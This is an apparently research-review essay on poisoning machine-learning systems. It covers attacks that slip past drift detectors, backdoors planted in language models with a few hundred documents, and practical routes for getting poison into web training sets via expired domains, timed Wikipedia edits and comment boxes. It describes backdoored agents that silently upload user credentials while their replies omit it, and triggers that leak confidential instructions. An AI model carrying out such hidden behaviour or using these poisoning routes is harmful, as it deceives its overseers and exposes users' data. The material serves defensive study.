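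Drift signals are also poor evidence of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of networks of connected devices, compared the alarms of a standard drift detector with the positions of the poisoned examples. When the attacker had flipped labels, no alarm coincided with a poisoned example. In one test with added noise and a poisoning rate of 40 percent, one alarm in 24 did. The comparison is narrow because an alarm may come later than the poison that caused it, but the results give an operator little reason to treat drift alarms as signs of poisoning.

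### Staying within the allowed change

Suppose honest traffic in the running example can shift by up to 0.05 radii, or 10 bytes, in a week, and the operator wants the detector to follow any such shift. The detector must then accept a week of data in which the average rises by 10 bytes. If an attacker can produce the same data, the detector must accept it too, because any test gives the same result on the same data. Twenty such weeks add up to a shift of one radius, after which the detector accepts the 900-byte attack request.

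Comparing this week with the one 20 weeks ago would show the total movement, but that would prove contamination only if honest traffic could not have moved so far in that time. If an operator knows that honest traffic never moves more than 0.3 radii in a year, they can enforce that limit as well, but they can't set such a limit if they expect the website to change a lot.

The argument also requires that clean data do not pull the center back. In the earlier analysis, this pull limited an attacker with 5 percent of the traffic to moving the center about 0.053 radii on average. To keep moving it by 0.05 radii a week, the attacker needs a growing share of the traffic. If the operator rebuilds the detector each week from that week's requests, and the detector accepts all the clean ones, that share rises from 5 percent in the first week to 34 percent in the tenth and 51 percent in the twentieth.

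There is no such pull when the attacker supplies all the relevant data. In the water treatment studies, the attacker controlled the only sensor reporting a tank's level. A clustering system that keeps a separate center for each group has the same problem if one group consists entirely of the attacker's points.

The operator could halve the allowed change to 0.025 radii a week. The attacker would then need 40 weeks, but the detector would also need 40 weeks to follow an honest change of one radius. Choosing how much to trust recent data is difficult even without an attacker. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) describes a learner that uses the latest r examples while the data drifts by at most Δ per step. Ignoring constants, its error is

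√(ν/r) + rΔ

where ν measures the complexity of the rules that the learner can choose from. The first term is random error, which falls with more data. The second comes from using outdated data. With ν = 1 and Δ = 0.0001, the two terms balance at about 460 examples, where each is about 0.05. A designer who makes the window ten times longer to slow down an attacker reduces the first term to 0.015 but raises the second to 0.46.

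Bhargava's *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* reports a similar drawback in a defense that looks for the drift poisoning causes. The defense detected that an attack was under way, but it made the anomaly detector perform worse.

### A detector built to ignore poison

Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing drift detectors cannot separate real from malicious drift, because they measure how much two sets of data differ without examining what the new data contains. Korycki and Krawczyk also distinguish attacks that corrupt scattered examples from attacks that insert a coherent group of false ones. A coherent group is harder to filter out because its members are consistent with one another, as the members of a real new cluster would be.

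Their own detector is a small neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct examples together with their labels. It tracks the trend in reconstruction error from batch to batch and signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps predict the later one. To keep poison from corrupting the network, the detector also limits the influence of extreme examples on each update and switches off inputs that look like noise.

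The researchers tested the new drift detector against five others on 12 data streams, half of them artificial, with between 1 million and 9.6 million examples each. They either flipped 5 to 25 percent of the labels at random or inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 examples. Each detector was used to decide when to retrain the same kind of classifier. The classifier using the new detector was the most accurate under both attacks, and its accuracy didn't fall sharply even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With enough inserted groups, the classifiers using the other five detectors did worse than random guessing.

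These results depend on Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that real drift becomes more and more common as the stream goes on, while attacks come periodically and make up a small part of the data. Their heaviest test with inserted groups used 25,000 poisoned examples, at most 2.5 percent of a stream. A method built on this assumption separates lasting changes from brief ones, whether or not they are malicious. It could mistake a one-day sale on a shopping site for an attack, or a months-long attack for drift. The simulated attacker also didn't respond to the detector or move in small steps, so the experiments don't test the 20-week attack.

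### Drift that detectors miss

A drift detector may also miss a change. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) gives two ways to construct such changes.

The first, a metric adversarial, exploits how the detector measures difference. Suppose a detector checks the length and the time of requests separately. If long requests shift from night to day and short ones shift from day to night, neither measurement changes on its own, so the detector misses the shift.

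The second, a window adversarial, exploits how the detector chooses which data to compare. Suppose file uploads make up 10 percent of requests on Mondays and none on other days. Any seven consecutive days include one Monday, so a detector that compares the last seven days with the seven before finds the same average share of uploads every time. In general, suppose the data at time t are a mixture of distributions P and Q, with a share f(t) from P. The detector misses the drift if, in every pair of windows it compares, f has the same average in both.

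Hinder and colleagues confirmed this on artificial streams of 1,000 points, using a statistical test whose p-value should be close to zero when there is drift. With two sliding windows of 100 points and a periodic change, the smallest p-value anywhere in the stream was between 0.27 and 0.39 in most runs. A fixed reference window of 100 points missed the same change, but one of 150 points caught it.

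Better design can fix much of this weakness. A pattern that fools two detectors with different windows must meet the conditions for both. Hinder and colleagues also report that detectors that look for any change within a single window are immune to window adversarials. The patterns are of limited use to a poisoner anyway, because a steady push in one direction changes the averages.

Operators can use a blind spot on purpose. When Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, detectors with one-day windows flagged every weekend, while those with one-week windows did not respond to the weekly cycle and mainly flagged the leak. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found a similar blind spot in detectors that monitor a model's prediction errors. Steady drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times normal, but drift that rose and fell in a wave left it at 0.8 times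 normal.

### Attacking a detector that has human help

Some malware scanners pass the most unusual programs to a human analyst. An attacker must then make the classifier label a malicious program harmless and keep the program off the analyst's list. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied this combination in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In their tests on Windows programs, 6,212 files arrived in a month and the analyst could examine the 500 that had drifted furthest from the training data.

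The attacker knows a tenth of the training data and uses it to design a trigger, a set of changes, such as adding unused space to the end of a file, that alter what the classifier measures but leave the program working. Adding the trigger to malware is an evasion attack and needs no access to the training process. To poison the system as well, the attacker uploads harmless programs that contain the trigger. Analysts correctly label them harmless, so the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless programs.

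Against the classifier alone, evasion succeeded 78 percent of the time without poisoning when changes were limited to 0.25 on a scale where each measurement runs from 0 to 1. Adding 1,000 poisoned programs raised this to 86 percent. With changes of up to 1, evasion succeeded every time without any poison.

The drift detector complicated the attack, because larger changes and more poison could both lower the overall success rate. One detector, CADE, compresses each program to a point and measures its distance from the center of the harmless programs. In a small version of CADE, raising the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance of the attacker's malware from that center, from 1.15 to 2.33. Yang and colleagues explain that the network has to keep the poisoned programs distinct to reconstruct them, and runs out of room near the center. It then places programs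 with the trigger further out, where they look more suspicious. In a larger version, which had more room, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. An operator can't rely on this effect, but it shows that a detector the attacker did not plan for may expose a slow, large-scale attack.

### Evidence from outside the data

People who think the exposure can be bounded can reply that an operator rarely has to decide from the data alone. Provenance, a record of where each item came from, can connect a change to its cause. If uploads begin on the day the website adds an upload page and come from 3,000 long-standing accounts, they are probably honest. If they come from 30 accounts opened last week, the operator can hold the uploads back. But honest newcomers have no history either, so the detector will adapt to them more slowly.

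Knowing who sent data isn't enough to tell whether the sender is malicious. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send updates to a server that can identify the source of each update. *KeTS* (2025) reports that defenses still often misclassify honest devices with unusual data as attackers.

Requiring independent sources to agree makes it harder for one attacker to fake a change. *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2019) considers sensors that each raise an alarm when they detect a change, where an attacker controls some of the sensors. The number of alarms needed for a decision must exceed the number of compromised sensors, or they could fake a change by themselves. It also can't exceed the number of honest sensors, or the compromised ones could block a decision by staying silent. With three compromised sensors out of ten, the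 rule should require between four and seven alarms.

In the worst case, the operator has to wait for the fourth honest sensor to detect the change. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) adds that a real change may affect only some of the honest sensors. If it affects only three, a rule that needs four alarms may never respond to it. The sources must also actually be separate, because one person with four accounts could supply all four alarms.

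Delayed acceptance gives the operator time to collect such evidence. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) studies sensors that report repeatedly, a fraction of which are malicious. A learner that can wait for all the reports can judge each sensor on its whole record and use standard robust methods. The problem is substantially harder if the learner has to commit to an estimate at every step, and the error bound for the paper's algorithm then grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

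The 24-hour delay that Kloft and Laskov suggested would also leave time for a victim to report a break-in or for staff to confirm a redesign. If no such report or confirmation arrives, the operator knows little more about who caused the change, and the detector is a day out of date. But accepting a bad batch can also slow adaptation. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, found that poisoning one task in a series damaged both a model's retention of earlier tasks and its ability to learn new ones.

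Human review can add knowledge of the site's policy and of what a program does, but it limits adaptation to the speed of the reviewers. At ten minutes each, the 500 programs in the malware study would take one analyst about two working weeks. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that an attacker can waste this time by sending examples that look new and informative, even if the expert recognizes every one of them as malicious.

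A fixed, trusted test set lets the operator check for harm without first finding its cause. In the running example, the set would include the 900-byte attack request, and the operator would reject any update that made the detector accept it. This works however small the weekly steps are, because each update is checked against the same set rather than against last week's detector. Rejecting the update is also right when honest customers caused the shift, since the detector would still let the attack through. However, the detector then falls behind those customers until someone redesigns it, for example to measure something besides length. The set protects only against attacks that resemble the ones in it.

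*GShield* (2025), a defense for federated learning, learns what honest updates look like in an initial "safe round" that it assumes is free of attackers. *GShield* claims to need no clean auxiliary data, but the safe round serves the same purpose by providing a trusted reference. An attacker present from the start would help define what counts as honest.

### How large a change an attacker can hide or fake

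Mathematical work on change detection quantifies how much of the problem would remain without outside evidence. In *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, Li and Yu (2021) consider a series whose clean average jumps at an unknown time. An attacker supplies a share ε of the data and can change tactics at every step. If the clean data has standard deviation σ, the attacker can completely hide a jump smaller than about σ√ε, ignoring constants. As in the earlier proof, the attacker does this by choosing poison that makes the mixture look the same before and after the jump.

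*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended this to data that arrives one point at a time. If the jump is below the threshold, any detector with at most an α chance of ever giving a false alarm has, in the worst case, at least a 1 − α chance of never detecting the jump. For moderate jumps above the threshold, the necessary delay is inversely proportional to the square of the jump, so a jump half the size takes four times as long to detect.

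An attacker can also fake a change. Li and Yu altered some values in a record of daily air pollution in Beijing from 2017 to 2021. An existing method designed to tolerate outliers found two changes in the original record, but only a false change in January 2020 in the altered one. Li and Yu's method found the same two changes in both versions.

It could do so because an attacker who poisons a limited share of the data can fake only a limited change. In the earlier bell-curve example, an attacker who controls 5 percent of the traffic could disguise a difference of at most about 13 bytes between two clean averages. That is enough to fake one week of the allowed 10-byte drift, but not two. Making the full 200-byte shift look legitimate would take about 41 percent of the traffic.

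No analysis of the same data can resolve the ambiguity about shifts below the threshold, however long the operator waits. Without a reliable limit on ε, shifts of any size are ambiguous. Operators can establish that limit by checking accounts, capping what each one contributes and using independent sources. The main drawback is slower adaptation to new users and local changes. The remaining ambiguity may still matter if the attacker's target is close. In this example, 13 bytes is 0.066 radii, and the nearest exploit in Kloft and Laskov's experiment lay 0.058 radii beyond the edge.

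## Does the size of a web training set dilute poison?

Large language models have several protections that a small detector lacks. Developers train them on so much text that any one source makes up a tiny part. Even Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in a modern pretraining corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Filters remove much of the junk before training, and post-training can correct bad behavior. Developers also build most models in separate training runs and test each one before release, so an attacker can't shift a live model a little every week and watch the result.

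Dilution protects a model only if the harm depends on the share of poisoned data. The bounds from robust statistics shrink with this share, ε. If an attacker supplies a millionth of the data, ε/(1 − ε) is also about a millionth. For some attacks, however, the harm depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier pretraining experiments gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), that means 260 million tokens of poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using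 computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 50 means each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then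 noticeably degraded.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the largest model's training text, the share used in earlier work, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

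Large models tend to need fewer examples to learn than small ones, which could have hidden a dilution effect. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about as well across this fourfold range of clean data.

The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviors. In one test, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison share from 0.1 to 5 percent, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. In another test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly weakened the attack.

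### Why clean text does not compete

Dilution works when clean data pulls against the poison. Every clean request to the averaging detector pulls its center back, wherever the attacker is trying to move it. But a web page about gardening does not show a language model what should follow a trigger phrase that the page does not contain. Suppose k poisoned documents and m clean ones contain the phrase. The poison share among the documents that matter is then

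k / (k + m)

If only the attacker uses a phrase, every document that contains it is the attacker's, however large the corpus is. The attacker needs only enough of these documents for the model to learn the pattern.

Dilution probably protects subjects that many people write about much better than obscure ones. Suppose an attacker uses 250 poisoned documents to change how a model describes a company. If the company appears in 100,000 clean documents, the poisoned ones make up only 0.25 percent of the documents about it, and if the corpus grows tenfold, their share falls to about 0.025 percent. If the company appears in only 20 clean documents, the poisoned share is 93 percent. These shares are only a rough guide to the attack's effect, because models also generalize from related text.

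Clean text can also interfere with a rare trigger indirectly, because training on any text changes the same parameters. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. So it is a little surprising that clean text mixed in with the poison made so little difference.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation. They analyzed a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two classes. The attacker adds a trigger to a share ε of the examples in one class and gives them the other class's label. If the neuron can only reweight fixed features of its input, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack is proportional to

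ε^(−1/2)

If it can instead form a new feature that responds to the trigger, the necessary strength is proportional to

ε^(−1/4)

An attacker with a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case, but only about three times as strong in the second. In experiments on four datasets, including small photographs and handwritten digits, networks that learned their own features needed weaker triggers at every poison share. The theory still predicts some dilution, since the trigger has to be about twice as strong if clean data grows 20-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same. The theory shows why dilution is a weak defense against a backdoor but doesn't fully explain why the number of documents stayed nearly constant.

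### Harder behaviors

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that Souly and colleagues' largest model was far smaller than frontier models. Their result makes it more plausible that a small number of poisoned documents could compromise a frontier model, but does not prove that 250 documents could teach such a model a complicated behavior. Souly and colleagues also left open whether harder behaviors need more poison.

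*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in fine-tuning. The attacker trains and publishes the whole model, so the experiment is about how much poison a model needs, not how a stranger could supply it. The model is an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands. When its instructions give the year as 2026, it adds a command that uploads the user's credentials, and its reply doesn't mention the upload.

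The researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. The model never learned the behavior reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up nearly half the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Near this threshold, four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had success rates from 23 to 99.7 percent. The results again suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so they are weak evidence about dilution at the scale of the web.

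Some attacks need far fewer examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack on an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model. The attack failed with 10 poisoned examples and succeeded every time with 25, although the researchers ran each setting only once in this test. A "near-constant" count therefore barely changes with the amount of clean data in a given setting, but it can differ greatly between behaviors or training methods.

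Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried an even harder attack, poisoning only the pretraining data to make the finished agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on computers at the AI company Anthropic. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker would plant in something the agent reads. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poison. The table shows how often a finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

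| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were easier to poison with the same data, so model size gave no protection over this range. But the attack needed a lot of poison. Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount, using the largest model and the rare string, with a single run at each level. The success rate fell from 20 percent at a poison share of 0.1 percent to 0.8 percent at 0.01 percent. It was 1.4 percent at the lowest share, 0.0005 percent, and the researchers attributed the slight rise to chance.

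That lowest share amounted to 2,500 short documents with about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Roughly the same amount of poisoned text reliably made their pretrained models produce gibberish, but this agent ran the attacker's command on only about one prompt in 70, even with 32 attempts at each. Some of the gap is probably because running a command is a harder behavior to instill than gibberish, and some may come from post-training, which Souly and colleagues' pretrained models did not undergo. Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the text fell together, and we can't tell from the experiment which mattered.

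### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can even make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists still answered in English. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture required produced no German.

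Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model work out what the German influence belongs to. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of writing number lists always appear together. The model can attribute the influence to the task, which has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists include the task but not the influence, so the name becomes the better explanation. In a simplified version of their formula, the strength of the backdoor is

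L = 1 / (1 + t/p + t/(s + m))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and m is the number of clean examples of the same task. The constants s and t measure how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. L runs from 0 for no effect to 1 for the full effect. With the illustrative values s = 50 and t = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones. With only 250 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 0.14, however much clean data there is. In this model, adding clean data never weakens the backdoor, and the number of poisoned examples limits how strong it can get.

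The same thing happened with a small image classifier. After training on 500 mislabeled digits with a white patch, it gave the attacker's label to 9.8 percent of patched digits from other classes. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits without the patch raised that share to 60.5 percent.

The effect requires clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. They also found that adding more clean data weakened the backdoor once a batch, the group of examples a model processes before each parameter update, contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. They did not test pretraining. Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded with far fewer poisoned examples per batch. A batch for their largest model would have needed about a billion tokens to contain even one of the 250 documents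 on average. One possible reason for the difference is that hundreds of random tokens are a very obvious pattern, while the number lists carry only a faint trace of German.

Clarke and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which dilution helped the defender. In one, a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when poison made up less than about 5 percent of the human preference data. In the other, a hidden trait almost stopped passing between models when a quarter of the training data came from a model without it. So clean data weakens some backdoors, but a developer can't assume it will weaken a particular one.

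### Damage to general quality

Poison can also make a model worse at everything, with no trigger involved. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this with pairs of models that differed only in whether their training text contained poison. The models had between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters. The researchers tested each pair on clean text. In this case perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, so a lower value is better. The damage is the relative increase:

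Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

If poison raises perplexity from 20 to 21, Δ is 0.05. Across the poison shares they tested, the damage approximately followed

Δ ≈ Cε^a

The constant C sets the overall level of damage, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage falls as the poison share shrinks. Reducing the share tenfold reduces the damage tenfold if a = 1, about 32-fold if a = 1.5 and 100-fold if a = 2.

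In a simple theory of training, a should be 2. Imagine a model with one parameter, trained to the value that gives the lowest error on clean data. Near that value, the error curve looks like the bottom of a bowl, so moving the parameter by a distance x adds ½hx² to the error, where h measures how steeply the bowl curves. Poison pulls the parameter to one side with a force proportional to its share, εg. The parameter settles where the bowl pushes back equally hard:

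hx = εg, so x = εg/h

The added error is then

½hx² = ε²g² / (2h)

The averaging detector behaves the same way. If 5 percent of requests are poison, each 700 bytes long, the average moves from 500 to 510 bytes and the squared error is 100. Doubling the share of poison doubles the movement to 20 bytes and quadruples the squared error to 400.

Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of parameters if the error changes smoothly and has a well-defined minimum. If training stops before reaching the minimum, a small change to the model changes the error in direct proportion, and the exponent a can be 1. But smooth curves allow only whole-number exponents, and the fitted exponents were generally not whole numbers. Either at least one of the assumptions must fail in real training, or the poison shares must be too large for the small-share theory to apply. An exponent below 2 means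 dilution reduces the damage more slowly than the simple theory predicts.

The researchers' own explanation is that a language model learns some things very slowly, and that poison has the most influence on exactly those things. As training continues for a time T, the error from clean patterns that the model has not yet learned shrinks in proportion to T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows in proportion to T^γ. When the two effects are in balance, the exponent is

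a = 2β / (β + γ)

If β is twice γ, for example, a is 4/3. Measurements on a 168-million-parameter model gave some support to the idea that models learn some things extremely slowly. But the explanation also depends on the training runs having lasted about as long as it takes to reach the balance, which Halder and colleagues did not establish.

Early in training, a was near 1 in both smaller and larger models. It then rose in the larger models and fell in the smaller ones towards 0, where damage would no longer depend on the poison share. At the end of the planned training, both a and C were higher for larger models. Increasing C raises the damage, while increasing a makes it fall faster as poison becomes rarer, so larger models aren't necessarily more sensitive at every poison share. For example, if a small model follows Δ = ε and a large one follows Δ = 3ε^1.5, the large model is damaged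 more when the poison share is above about 11 percent and less when it is below.

### Count or share

These results are compatible because they measure different effects. Halder and colleagues used poison similar to Souly and colleagues', with a trigger followed by random text, but tested their models on clean text without the trigger. The same poisoned documents can therefore plant a backdoor whose success depends on the number of those documents and cause general damage that depends on their share of the training data.

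At very small shares, the general damage is negligible. If a were 1, a share of 0.00016 percent would do about 6,000 times less damage than a share of 1 percent. The fitted law may not hold for shares that small, but even at a share of 0.1 percent, Hu and colleagues found that poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean ones on average across standard tests. A developer who checks only general quality before release would probably miss the backdoor.

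Halder and colleagues' mathematical model also shows how the same share of poison can have very different effects. Suppose a model learns a million separate facts from 1,000 clean documents each. If an attacker adds 0.1 percent poison at random, each fact gets about one poisoned document, which the clean ones easily outweigh. If there is only one clean document per fact, the same share of poison reaches only one fact in a thousand, but it makes up half the evidence for each fact it reaches. An attacker who can choose which fact to target can concentrate all the poison there.

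General damage meets most of the conditions for the bounds from robust statistics. A developer who can limit the share of poison in the training set can limit the harm, because the attacker has to change the model's behavior on text that clean documents also cover. The bounds also assume that clean data is regular, which is more doubtful. If rare patterns with a large influence cause the fractional exponents, as Halder and colleagues propose, the bounds could understate the damage.

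A backdoor's 0.00016 percent share of the training set is far below what a robust average can tolerate, but that tolerance doesn't extend to the few documents that contain the trigger. A developer could train the model to ignore any pattern that appears in only a few hundred documents, but the model would then also ignore much of what the web contains about small towns, rare diseases and little-used programming languages.

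## Does poison on the web reach and survive training?

In the experiments on dilution, the researchers put the poison directly into the training set. An outsider has to publish it on the web and hope that a developer collects it, filters don't remove it, and its effect survives post-training.

### Expired domains and timed edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that an attacker could be sure of reaching a training set through large image collections. Because of storage costs, copyright and privacy concerns, most maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the pictures, and each user downloads the pictures again, perhaps years later. Website owners only lease their domain names, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve a different picture from the old address.

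In 2023, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of the image dataset LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. A dataset could be vulnerable as soon as it was released. COYO-700M took almost a year to compile, and on the day of its release, 0.1 percent of its pictures were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their servers returned only error messages.

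The attacker can't edit the captions but can buy domains whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset. The model they trained on it gave the target picture the attacker's label in 60 percent of cases.

Text datasets built from Wikipedia had a similar weakness. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but language models learn from snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict, usually to within half an hour, when it will reach a particular article. If the attacker makes a malicious edit just before then, the edit stays in the snapshot even if editors soon repair the live page.

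Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of past edits to estimate that attackers could get malicious text into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2. A real attacker would probably manage much less, because these estimates ignore bans on offending addresses and limits on how fast one person can edit. That could still be enough for an attack that needs only a few hundred documents.

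After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the image datasets added cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so users can discard any picture that no longer matches. Checking hashes stops the expired-domain attack, but it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized or saved in another format. Of 3.3 million pictures in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large datasets released after the researchers' first warning had no hashes.

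Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Judging by past edits, editors would catch about 90 percent of malicious changes within a day, compared with 50 percent within five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

### From a comment box to a training set

Both defenses need someone who knows what the data should look like. The rest of the web has no original copy to compare against and no editors who check every page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a comment on an ordinary web page would end up in a training set. The method is to multiply the chances of getting through each stage:

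P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes filters)

The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of the pages, then processed the copies with the software used to make Dolma 3, an open training set.

| Stage | Share that continues |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
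| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5 percent. The overall chance is therefore

p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percent. To place n documents, an attacker has to try n/p pages. For the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, that is

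250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Most of these attempts end as soon as the attacker's software finds that a page has no comments. The number of comments it actually has to post is only

250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

which is well within reach of an automated program.

Few pages are filtered out because of the poison itself. The filters judge whole pages, and they kept 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments, compared with 5.5 percent of pages with poisoned ones. Judging whole pages may also explain why attackers gain little by polishing their text. When the researchers had a language model revise comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed the filters, survival did not improve significantly.

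Real attackers would probably need more attempts than this. The researchers did not post anything on live websites, where spam filters and moderators would remove some comments. Many sites also require an account. In a separate count of pages with comment systems, only about 23 percent had a form that anyone could use without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to try more than 800,000 to place 250 documents. The sample was also limited to pages the crawler had already collected, and an attacker can't be sure it will return to a page after the comment appears. AI companies' crawlers and filters may make poisoning easier or harder than the public ones do.

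The 250 documents were also much longer than the comments, averaging about 1,700 tokens each, compared with 37.5 words. Even if 250 comments all got through, they would contain only about 3 percent as much text, and nobody has shown that so little is enough to poison a model.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Advertising probably doesn't offer an easier route, even though anyone can pay a network to put text on thousands of websites. The same researchers examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text ads. About 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders. A browser fills them by running a program when someone visits the page, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

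Some crawlers do run these programs, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a full browser. Most of the ads appeared inside frames that keep their contents separate from the page, so a text extractor can't read them. About 6 percent of the ad slots contained readable text, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code. Web designers built the frames for other reasons, but the frames also keep this kind of poison out.

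Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test whether poison survives this step, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of the pages, but strings of random characters survived in only 1.2 percent. Harmful answers to dangerous questions survived in 70 percent, but the trigger phrase meant to elicit them survived in only 6.7 percent.

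If a developer rewrote every page, the number of attempts needed to place 250 product claims would rise from 190,000 to about 290,000. For random characters, the number would rise to about 16 million, even if they passed the earlier filters as easily as ordinary sentences. Rewriting therefore works well against strange text but poorly against plausible lies, because a faithful paraphrase preserves their meaning.

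### What post-training removes

Post-training might still undo the effect of any poison that gets through. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, using models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poison, and then post-trained it on clean examples and preferences. The poison consisted of invented conversations between a user and a chatbot, written in the formats of five other models because an outsider would not know the developer's format.

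In one attack, a trigger made the model produce gibberish. After post-training, some poisoned models still produced gibberish for every prompt containing the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. The attack survived post-training even when only 0.001 percent of the data, about a million tokens, was poisoned. In another attack, a trigger made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. When triggered, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more text than clean models did when given a well-known handwritten request.

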